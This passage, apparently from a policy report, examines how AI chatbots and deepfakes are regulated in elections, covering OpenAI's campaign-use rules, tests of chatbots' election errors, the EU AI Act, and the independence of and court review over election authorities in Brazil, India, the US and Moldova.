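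Those general principles don't fit the Brazilian rule perfectly. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to avoid a subject just because it is politically sensitive, so a voter who asks about the best candidate is likely to get a neutral overview of the field. ITS Rio counted such answers as ranking. Most people would probably find the overview more useful than a refusal, and if the court agrees, it should say so in the rule.

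OpenAI left some uses outside the plan's main scope, including programs that other companies build on its models. The Brazilian rule also binds companies that offer such programs to the public, but the court would have to find each company. OpenAI also argued that it was not responsible for what outside apps display inside ChatGPT, and that the duty to act against coordinated accounts did not apply to its services.

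OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's images carry signed records of origin and an invisible watermark, and that supported audio carries an inaudible watermark. Anyone can upload a file to a public OpenAI tool to check for these marks, though the company acknowledged that a missing mark does not prove a file was made without AI. Text carries no mark, so the method would not help with articles like those that Iranian operatives wrote with ChatGPT.

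The plan also sets out what OpenAI allows campaigns to do:

| Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech that a person will deliver | Writing campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts |
| Suggesting slogans and themes | Tailoring messages to individual voters or groups |
| Summarising polls for internal use | Deciding which voter gets which message |
| Planning events and budgets | Running a public campaign chatbot |
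| Making documents accessible | Inventing endorsements or letters from voters |

OpenAI also refuses political advertisements. On paper, these limits go further than most election law. A party in Britain may lawfully use AI to write ten thousand different emails, but using ChatGPT to do it would break OpenAI's terms. In practice, the company has to distinguish a staff member drafting a speech from one drafting a mass email, and a campaign can pass off a mass email as a speech.

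Companies also change their policies without a vote or a hearing. In 2024 Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer, yet in both of ITS Rio's 2026 tests Gemini ranked candidates in 91% of its answers. Anthropic used to prohibit campaign material broadly, but since September 2025 it has allowed ordinary political writing and prohibited uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target individual voters. Each change may be reasonable, but an authority that relied on the earlier policy would learn of the change only when the next campaign started.

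Ahead of the American midterms of November 2026, OpenAI backed legislation to create new rules for AI in elections, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. A company that already restricts campaign use gains from a law that makes its competitors do the same, though that is no reason to reject such a law.

### Wrong answers about elections

A chatbot that recommends nobody can still mislead voters by getting the facts wrong. Demos tested five services on a single day in the run-up to the 2026 Scottish election: ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika. It found factual errors in 34.1% of the responses, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026). The services gave the wrong election date and wrong information about voter identity documents,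 and invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal.

Reliability varied significantly between the services. Replika is a companion app that few people would consult about voting, while AI Overviews appear above Google results whether or not the user wants an AI answer. A voter's risk depends on which service they use, so the average of 34.1% is a poor guide to any of them. The test also covered only one day, and a company can correct a wrong date within hours of hearing about it.

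The error about identity documents arises because voters in Scotland need photo ID for UK Parliament elections but not for Scottish Parliament elections. A chatbot that draws on general British sources will tend to give the wrong rule for Scottish Parliament elections, and a voter without photo ID who believes it may not vote. Similar errors are likely wherever regional and national elections have different rules.

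Tests elsewhere have produced very different rates:

- In 2023 the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics questioned Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of its answers contained factual errors.
- In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, an American research effort, had election officials and other experts rate five models' answers to 26 questions that voters might ask. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate, from 19% for GPT-4 to 65% for Gemini.
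- In May 2026 ITS Rio found false or invented information in 4% of answers, the same rate as in March. One chatbot gave a presidential hopeful's former party as his current one.

ITS Rio mostly asked chatbots who the best candidate was, and they often replied with cautious lists that left little to get wrong. The errors Demos found concerned voting procedures and candidates' records, where an answer has to be specific. These figures are therefore not evidence that chatbots know Brazil better than Scotland. The tests also used different questions, services and definitions of an error, so they do not show a clear improvement over time.

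The Brazilian research centre InternetLab concluded in September 2026 that generative AI tools had been reinforcing distrust in the electoral system (Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*). An answer can do that even if every statement in it is true, for instance by giving a debunked claim about voting machines as much space as the official audits.

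Demos polling in the week before the May 2026 elections found that 20% of adults said they had used an AI chatbot or AI search to find information about the elections, which Demos put at more than 10 million people. Yet 49% said they did not trust chatbots on elections, the same share that distrusted social media. People evidently use tools they doubt, and some will check the answers elsewhere.

Authorities can do more about chatbots that answer voting questions than about almost any other use of AI, because they hold the correct answers. Even a commission with no power over campaign content is responsible for telling people when and how to vote. It can publish dates, polling places and ID rules in a form that chatbots can easily read, test the main chatbots every week during a campaign, and report errors to the companies. Demos wants the British government to go further and close the gap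 in regulation.

Brazil's court also runs its own chatbot, ChatVote, on its website and voting app. It answers questions about polling places, biometric registration and the election calendar. In October 2026 the court offered it to the regional courts for their websites, as Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026) reported. ChatVote will help people who already visit an official site, but it won't change the answers people get from ChatGPT.

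### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates AI developers through the AI Act of 2024, a general law that covers elections as one risk among many. Two parts of the law are relevant to campaigns.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, developers of generative AI must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire and art. A campaign that publishes a fake video of a rival would therefore have to label it, even in an EU country with no election rule on deepfakes. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

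Article 50 also covers open-source systems, so the law reaches developers that no election authority has an agreement with. In practice, however, a user who runs an open-source model on their own computer can remove the marking, and the text that ChatGPT produced for Brazilian users in August 2026 still had no marking.

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote as high-risk. Their developers must assess and reduce risks, keep records, allow human oversight and register the system in a public database. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Tools whose output does not reach voters directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics, are exempt.

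Whether an AI system is high-risk under the EU's definition depends on what its developer intends it for. A party's persuasion chatbot would very probably qualify. ChatGPT, Gemini and their competitors normally would not, even when a voter asks them for advice, because they are general tools whose makers prohibit or disclaim this use. The Brazilian rule is based on the answer the voter receives, so it covers the systems that the EU's definition tends to miss.

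The high-risk duties have also been delayed. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. For uses listed in Annex III, they will now apply from 2 December 2027, after France's presidential election that spring. Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their makers significantly change the design.

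Election authorities will not usually enforce any of this. For high-risk systems in elections, the Act requires governments to appoint their data protection authority or another body that meets the same independence conditions. This keeps supervision away from ministries, unlike India's rules for platforms. But an election commission that discovers a persuasion chatbot a week before the vote will have to pass the case to another regulator, which may never have handled an election complaint.

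## Independence, free speech and the courts

An authority that can get a deepfake deleted within hours can also get a genuine video deleted, and a governing party gains more from controlling an authority with stronger powers. Independence from the government reduces that danger, but independent officials also make mistakes and exceed their powers, so someone outside the authority has to be able to overrule them. Brazil is weakest on outside review, and India on appointments. In the United States, judges review limits on political speech so strictly that they have already struck down several deepfake laws.

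### Brazil: one court with three jobs

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the campaign rules, runs the vote and judges the disputes. Its defenders mainly cite its speed. Fernando Neisser told Courthouse News that an ordinary court might need a month to remove content that the electoral courts can take down in one or two hours. Ana Paula de Barcellos, who thinks the court's rule-making power is open to dispute, still considers its enforcement relatively effective. She said the court struggles to act against accounts abroad but can punish the parties and candidates in Brazil who benefit from them.

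The case for the judges' impartiality is more mixed. They are unelected and have a four-year limit, so it is hard for any group to control them for long. But the president appoints two of the seven, both lawyers, from lists that the Supreme Court prepares. In 2026 President Lula was a candidate, and he had appointed both of the lawyers then on the court.

The electoral court faces limited outside checks. The Supreme Court can review its decisions on constitutional grounds, but three of the eleven Supreme Court justices also sit on the electoral court and may take part in the review. Another check is that courts usually cannot act until someone other than the judge complains that a post is unlawful, but the 2022 resolution on identical copies weakened this requirement.

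Leaver reports that the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression accepted that guidelines from Brazilian judges had helped to contain anti-democratic content after the 2022 election. But she objected that judges had forced the removal of many posts and blocked profiles on their own initiative, sometimes in confidential decisions. A confidential decision is hard to appeal for anyone who cannot read it.

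Public hearings provide another check, though the judges decide what to do with the comments. The court's draft rules for 2026 would have let individuals pay to promote criticism of the government's performance before the official campaign. Boselli and colleagues report that the court dropped the proposal after strong criticism at the hearings. They agree with that decision, because campaigns could have used the exception to pay for disguised attacks on their opponents. But banning such promotion also helps governments, which have their own public communication budgets, and voters cannot replace the judges who made that trade-off.

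### Did the court treat both sides alike?

In the best-known rulings of the 2026 campaign, Flávio Bolsonaro's party won the cases about the football video and the avatar, and Lula's coalition won its case against Meta.

Only the avatar case divided the judges, and the division partly followed who had appointed them. Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, Jair Bolsonaro's two appointees to the Supreme Court, voted for his son's party, while the two lawyers Lula had appointed voted against it. But Dias Toffoli, whom Lula had put on the Supreme Court in 2009, joined Bolsonaro's appointees in the majority. The judges may have honestly disagreed about what counts as campaign material, since a court with fixed political blocs would also have split in the Meta case.

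Three rulings are too few to show that the court was fair when the campaigns filed hundreds of complaints. Counting how many complaints each side won would help only a little, because a campaign that files many weak ones will lose more often even if the court is fair. The time from complaint to first decision would be a better measure, since judges can favour a candidate by handling the other side's complaints more slowly. The court could publish those times by party without revealing anything confidential.

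Changes in the case law, such as the looser reading of the deepfake ban in September, are a separate problem. If the same institution writes and interprets a rule, its judges can change the rule's meaning mid-campaign without holding the hearings or meeting the March deadline required for changes to the text.

### India: who chooses the commissioners

India's chief election commissioner is hard to dismiss because parliament can do so only by the procedure for removing a Supreme Court judge. The dispute is over appointments, which the government of the day controlled for decades. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ordered that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose the commissioners until parliament passed a law on the subject.

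In December 2023, India's parliament passed a law on how election commissioners are chosen. It replaced the chief justice on the selection committee with a cabinet minister picked by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. Opposition politicians and the Association for Democratic Reforms, a transparency group, challenged the law in court, arguing that it undid the independence the Supreme Court had called for in a ruling that March. The government replied that parliament had done what the ruling invited it to do, and that a commission can be independent without a judge on its selection committee.

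In March 2024, weeks before a general election, the Supreme Court refused to suspend the act while it considered the challenge. Two new commissioners chosen under the act then helped run that election. In February 2025 Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition, dissented from the choice of the next chief commissioner and asked the committee to wait for a court hearing due within days. The government appointed Gyanesh Kumar without waiting.

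The old system was formally no more independent, yet T. N. Seshan, appointed under it, enforced the campaign code strictly against every party in the 1990s. Nascimento's finding that commissioners with secure terms tend to have more autonomy in practice is also somewhat reassuring, since Kumar's position is secure. But a commissioner whom the opposition voted against starts with less trust, and that matters most when the job is deciding which party's videos are unlawful.

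Opposition parties have repeatedly accused the Commission of being lenient towards the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Courts acted faster against an opposition AI video from September 2025 than against a BJP one from the same month, but this contrast is poor evidence about the Commission. A week after Congress, the main opposition party, posted a video of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's late mother scolding him, the Patna High Court ordered the party to take it down. A video from the BJP in Assam showed Muslims taking over the state if the party lost power. Three weeks after it appeared, the Supreme Court had only asked for a response to a petition against it. Different courts handled the two videos, and the Commission had not yet announced an election in either state, so its campaign code did not apply.

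When Gandhi accused the Commission of manipulating voter rolls in August 2025, Kumar said it recognised no ruling party or opposition and treated all parties as equals. One month into the 2024 general election campaign, the Commission had said it had acted on 38 of the BJP's 51 complaints, 51 of the 59 from Congress and 80 of the 90 from other parties.

Those figures suggest that the Commission did not ignore the opposition, whose complaints succeeded at a higher rate than the BJP's. They are not conclusive, because a letter asking for an explanation and a 48-hour ban on campaigning may both count as action. They also cover every kind of campaign complaint, and the Commission has published nothing similar for AI content. For the 2026 state elections it gave only a total of more than 11,000 posts, without saying how many came from each side.

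Independence also depends on the officials who send the notices. Indian law puts election officials under the Commission's control until the result is declared, but most then return to working for a state or national government. An official in BJP-governed Assam had to decide whether to act against the party that would probably still be in power after the election. Publishing each notice, with the party concerned and the reason, would protect honest officials and expose biased ones.

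### Strict scrutiny and the California laws

Powers Gardner and Cleland count thirty-one US states with election deepfake laws by mid-2026. Most of these laws face an obstacle in the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, and political speech most of all. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), a case about a man who had lied about winning a medal, the Supreme Court held that this protection generally extends even to deliberate lies. Exceptions such as defamation and fraud are old and narrow.

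If a law restricts speech because of its subject or message, judges apply strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would do so, and most laws fail this test.

The table shows how five state laws have fared:

| Law | What it does | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Bans deceptive digital content about candidates and elections | Struck down, August 2025 |
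| California, AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users report | Struck down, August 2025; state appealed |
| Minnesota, deepfake law | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election | Still in force |
| Minnesota, voting information law | Bans knowing falsehoods meant to stop people voting | Blocked for one group, August 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Requires disclaimers on negative AI advertisements | Blocked for one group and its organiser, September 2026 |

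California's governor signed AB 2839 on 17 September 2024, and Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California suspended it 15 days later, before the presidential election. The plaintiffs included Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. Mendez struck the law down permanently in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

He accepted that California had a compelling interest. Deepfakes can confuse voters and put them off voting, and the state had pointed to the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. The law failed on its drafting:

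- It punished content likely to harm a candidate or reduce confidence in an election but left flattering deepfakes alone. Favouring one side of an argument in this way is viewpoint discrimination, which American courts almost never allow.
- It required only that harm be reasonably likely, whereas defamation and fraud require something more concrete.
- Almost anyone who received the content could sue, even over a repost, which invited malicious lawsuits.
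- Satire had to carry a disclaimer that would often have filled the whole screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke".
- The state had not shown that milder measures would fail, such as existing defamation law, fact-checking or public education.

The argument for relying on corrections instead of a ban is least convincing in the final days of a campaign. California's expert said that deepfakes spread too quickly for a government to counter. The plaintiffs' expert replied that X's Community Notes, which let users add corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok already work at scale. Demos's later test of Grok and other chatbots before the Scottish election gives little reason to rely on them to correct deepfakes. Still, strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and California had imposed a ban without first trying anything else.

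Brazil's deepfake ban would avoid the first objection, because it covers content that helps a candidate as well as content that harms one. It would probably not avoid the others, since it applies to labelled videos and doesn't require proof that anyone could be misled. The reasoning also weighs against India's ten per cent label, because Mendez cited an earlier ruling in which judges rejected a compulsory warning that would have filled a fifth of an advertisement.

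The second California law failed for a different reason. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that it would have made platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez held that Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, overrode it, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by HLLI, the group that represents Kohls. If the ruling stands, no state can copy the platform liability that Brazil and South Korea rely on unless Congress allows it.

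### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's deepfake law has survived, but no appeal court has decided whether it is constitutional. Kohls challenged it too, over an AI video of Kamala Harris that he had labelled as parody in July 2024. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit agreed that he lacked standing, meaning that he had not shown the law threatened him. According to FindLaw, the trial judge had reasoned that his videos were obvious parodies that nobody would take for authentic. In California, Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, so Kohls's satire was at risk under that state's law.

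The second challenger, the Minnesota legislator Mary Franson, had a better argument. She had shared Elon Musk's X post of Kohls's video, and neither she nor Musk had labeled it a parody, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). She lost because she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, Bloomberg Law reported in *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X has also sued. Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* that a judge refused the company an early victory because it had not shown how the law could harm it. X's free speech claim may continue, so the law could still be struck down.

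The ruling on Minnesota's other law is more troubling for anyone drafting a narrow rule. That law does not mention AI and covers only the 60 days before an election. It applies only to people who know that a statement is materially false and intend it to stop someone from voting, according to the text in Libertarian Guide's *Court Upholds Ban on Knowing Falsehoods About Voting Mechanics and Voter Eligibility*. A trial judge had let the state enforce it, but on 20 August 2026 the Eighth Circuit (2026) sided with the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group that wants to say certain felons cannot vote.

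The problem was that the group's statements expressed a legal opinion. Minnesota lets felons vote unless they are in prison, but the group argues that the state constitution does not allow this. A felon who believed the group might not vote, but its claim is open to legal dispute in a way that the date of an election is not. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) notes that the ruling exempts only the group that sued, so the law still binds everyone else.

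Montana's law looked safer because it required only a label. Its sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said that it "just requires disclosure", according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, had sent out mailers about three candidates. Ellis said they added LGBTQ imagery to real photographs, but Bartel's lawyers denied that the mailers were fakes. The candidates complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, who enforces the state's campaign law.

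On 16 September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Judge Susan Watters barred the commissioner and the attorney general from enforcing the law against Bartel and his political committee. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that she found their fear of prosecution reasonable because of the complaints and the commissioner's actions during the primary. Kohls could not show a reasonable fear of prosecution in Minnesota. A law can therefore stay on the books for years if nobody enforces it, but active enforcement soon brings it before a judge.

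A disclosure rule can also favour one viewpoint. According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), Montana required disclaimers only on negative advertisements, so an AI video that made a candidate look heroic needed none.

### What rule could pass

Mendez suggested ways to narrow California's law. The state could cover only false speech that actually causes interference with voting, coercion or intimidation. It could limit the law to demonstrably false statements, such as the wrong date, place or method of voting. Or it could allow only candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech to bring a case. Powers Gardner and Cleland's proposal is similar but would also require proof of intent.

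Labeling rules have a fair chance of surviving in court if the labels are small and the law applies them evenly to paid advertising, whether it attacks or praises a candidate. Courts have generally accepted disclosure requirements more readily than bans. However, Judge Mendez refused to treat a disclaimer on satire like a campaign finance disclosure, so a legally safe law would exempt unpaid satire.

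A law drafted this way would cover the Connolly video's central claim that an election had been cancelled. It might miss the New Hampshire calls, which gave no false date and told people to save their vote for November. Covering those calls would require a separate ban on impersonating a candidate. Neither rule would cover the Bolsonaro avatar or the football video.

Even the narrowest rule will be hard to enforce. Powers Gardner and Cleland mention the case of Douglass Mackey, who posted images in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. He was convicted under a conspiracy law from the 1860s and 1870s, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025. The lie was clear, but prosecutors had not proved that he conspired with anybody. A state that wants to punish such lies needs an offence that one person can commit alone.

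American judges can act quickly, as when one suspended most of California's deepfake law 15 days after it was signed. But they mostly decide whether an authority may enforce a rule, and seldom whether a particular video should come down before an election. In Brazil a judge can decide within hours whether a video should come down, but the court making that decision also wrote the rule.

### More than 105 laws since 2011

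Few countries have courts as protective of speech as those in the United States. Leaver counts more than 105 laws against misinformation, disinformation and malinformation (true information used to cause harm) worldwide since 2011. Between 2011 and 2022, 78 countries adopted such a law. Many of these laws define false information loosely enough to cover satire or honest mistakes, and some punish it with years in prison. Nigeria, Tanzania, Thailand and Vietnam have used cybercrime laws to prosecute political speech.

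The study describes effects on election officials, voters and judges. Officials may have to monitor posts or request removals without extra money or staff, which takes people away from registration and polling. If the law keeps decisions secret, voters may suspect the authority of taking sides. Where officials can impose penalties before a court reviews them, the review often comes too late for the election. Judges also have to assess digital evidence in a hurry and sometimes depend on what the government gives them. Disputes about false information can then delay certification of a close result.

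Voters lose information when people censor themselves. Journalists in Tanzania told researchers that they avoided satire and even corrections after the authorities began enforcing a ban on misleading content. Leaver reports that civil society groups in some countries fear that neutral fact-checking will get them into trouble.

These examples cannot show how much harm the laws alone cause, because governments that jail critics are more likely to pass such laws and would probably find another charge if they had to. Leaver's comparison of Germany and Zambia supports this. Germany's 2017 law, since largely replaced by the EU's Digital Services Act, made platforms remove illegal posts quickly, and it worked alongside strong courts and independent data protection authorities. Zambia's cyber laws also put duties on online companies, but authorities there have used broad bans on false news against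 journalists. A rule copied from Brazil could likewise become a tool of the government in a country with less independent judges.

### Moldova's election under pressure

Moldova faces a real threat and has weak safeguards. Before its parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, journalists exposed a network of more than 250 fake accounts linked to Moscow, and the monitoring group Promo-LEX found over 500 accounts that spread deepfakes and fake endorsements. On election day, an attack sent more than 898 million malicious requests to the election commission's systems over 12 hours. Somebody also cloned the commission's website.

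The Moldovan state had been widening its powers for several years. In 2022 parliament broadened the legal definition of disinformation for broadcasters, and in 2024 it introduced fines for spreading false information that harms national security or public order. The media regulator suspended the licences of at least 12 broadcasters in 2022 and 2023. Many of them were linked to Ilan Șor's party, which the constitutional court banned in 2023 after investigations into illegal financing. The intelligence service has blocked an estimated 50 websites since 2020. Publishers often learn of a block afterwards and have no effective way to challenge it.

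Moldova's election commission does not enforce these laws, but it depends on the intelligence and cybersecurity services to protect its systems. The people Leaver's team interviewed mostly accepted the need for that cooperation, but were uneasy because no public document explained which body did what, or whether a security agency handled voter data.

In the last days before the vote, the commission and a court excluded two parties over campaign finance violations. The decisions were unrelated to the laws on false information, and the evidence of illegal money may have been sound. But the parties had almost no time to appeal, and voters saw the exclusions, the blocked sites and the security warnings together. Although the commission had only a small part in most of this, it risked looking like an arm of the security services. Publicly defining the limits of a commission's role can be as valuable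 as giving it a new power.

Leaver makes seven recommendations for election authorities, all in the direction of restraint. Authorities should:

1. publish the limits of their mandate;
2. answer false claims about voting with accurate information before seeking penalties;
3. explain decisions taken in emergencies, including their legal basis and duration;
4. follow written procedures and leave investigations and sanctions to courts or other competent bodies;
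5. build their own analytical skills, so that they rely less on other agencies;
6. keep information work in departments that don't enforce anything;
7. include false information in their ordinary risk planning instead of creating new enforcement bodies.

This advice suits a commission like Britain's or Moldova's. It fits less easily with the Brazilian model, in which the court has most of its effect through enforcement. The second recommendation also works only where the authority knows the truth. Argentina's election chamber could tell voters how and when to vote through a WhatsApp chatbot in 2023, but no commission can correct a faked private conversation that way.

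### Safeguards that recur

The American rulings, the Moldovan case and complaints from the Philippines suggest many of the same protections. In the Philippines, Leaver found no independent body to review the commission's removal orders. The first protection is a narrow definition of banned content, because it limits what officials can do when they enforce the rule. Moldova's fines for harmful "false information" let an official decide what is harmful, while a rule against giving the wrong polling date would leave officials very little discretion.

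Authorities should also publish their decisions, including the item, the rule it broke, who complained, and when the authority acted. Publishing totals, as India does, is not enough. Some cases need temporary secrecy, for example to protect the victim of a sexual deepfake, but the authority can still publish its reason with the name removed. In the Philippines, takedown announcements that gave little explanation led journalists and small parties to suspect selective enforcement.

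An appeal has to be fast and go to someone other than the official who made the decision. South Korea's three-day objection meets neither requirement near the end of a campaign. A panel of judges on call during the final week could hear the person who made the post by video link and decide the same day. Boselli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people judge content moderation less by the outcome than by how the platform handles it, including whether it gives notice, reasons and a clear deadline. They welcome the right to reasons and an appeal in Brazil's 2026 rules but consider it too limited.

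Special powers should end after the election, because the argument for removing a video on thin evidence is that voters are about to choose. California's law would have continued for 60 days after the vote. Under Brazil's 2019 rules, removal orders lapsed after the election unless a final ruling had confirmed them, but since 2021 they have stayed in force unless a judge lifts them. A better default would restore the post after a fixed period, unless the complainant wins a full hearing. Whole laws can also outlast their purpose. Bolivia repealed a 2020 decree that punished false information about Covid-19, but Leaver describes such reversals as rare.

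Equal access for small parties is easy to overlook because it can fail without anyone breaking a rule. An independent candidate without lawyers or monitoring staff may not know which office to call. The authority can offer a complaint form that candidates can complete without a lawyer, give every candidate the same emergency contact, and assign a duty lawyer in the last week of the campaign. It can also compare how long small and large parties wait for an answer. If independents regularly wait a day and the governing party waits an hour, the authority is giving one side an advantage, even if its officials don't intend to.
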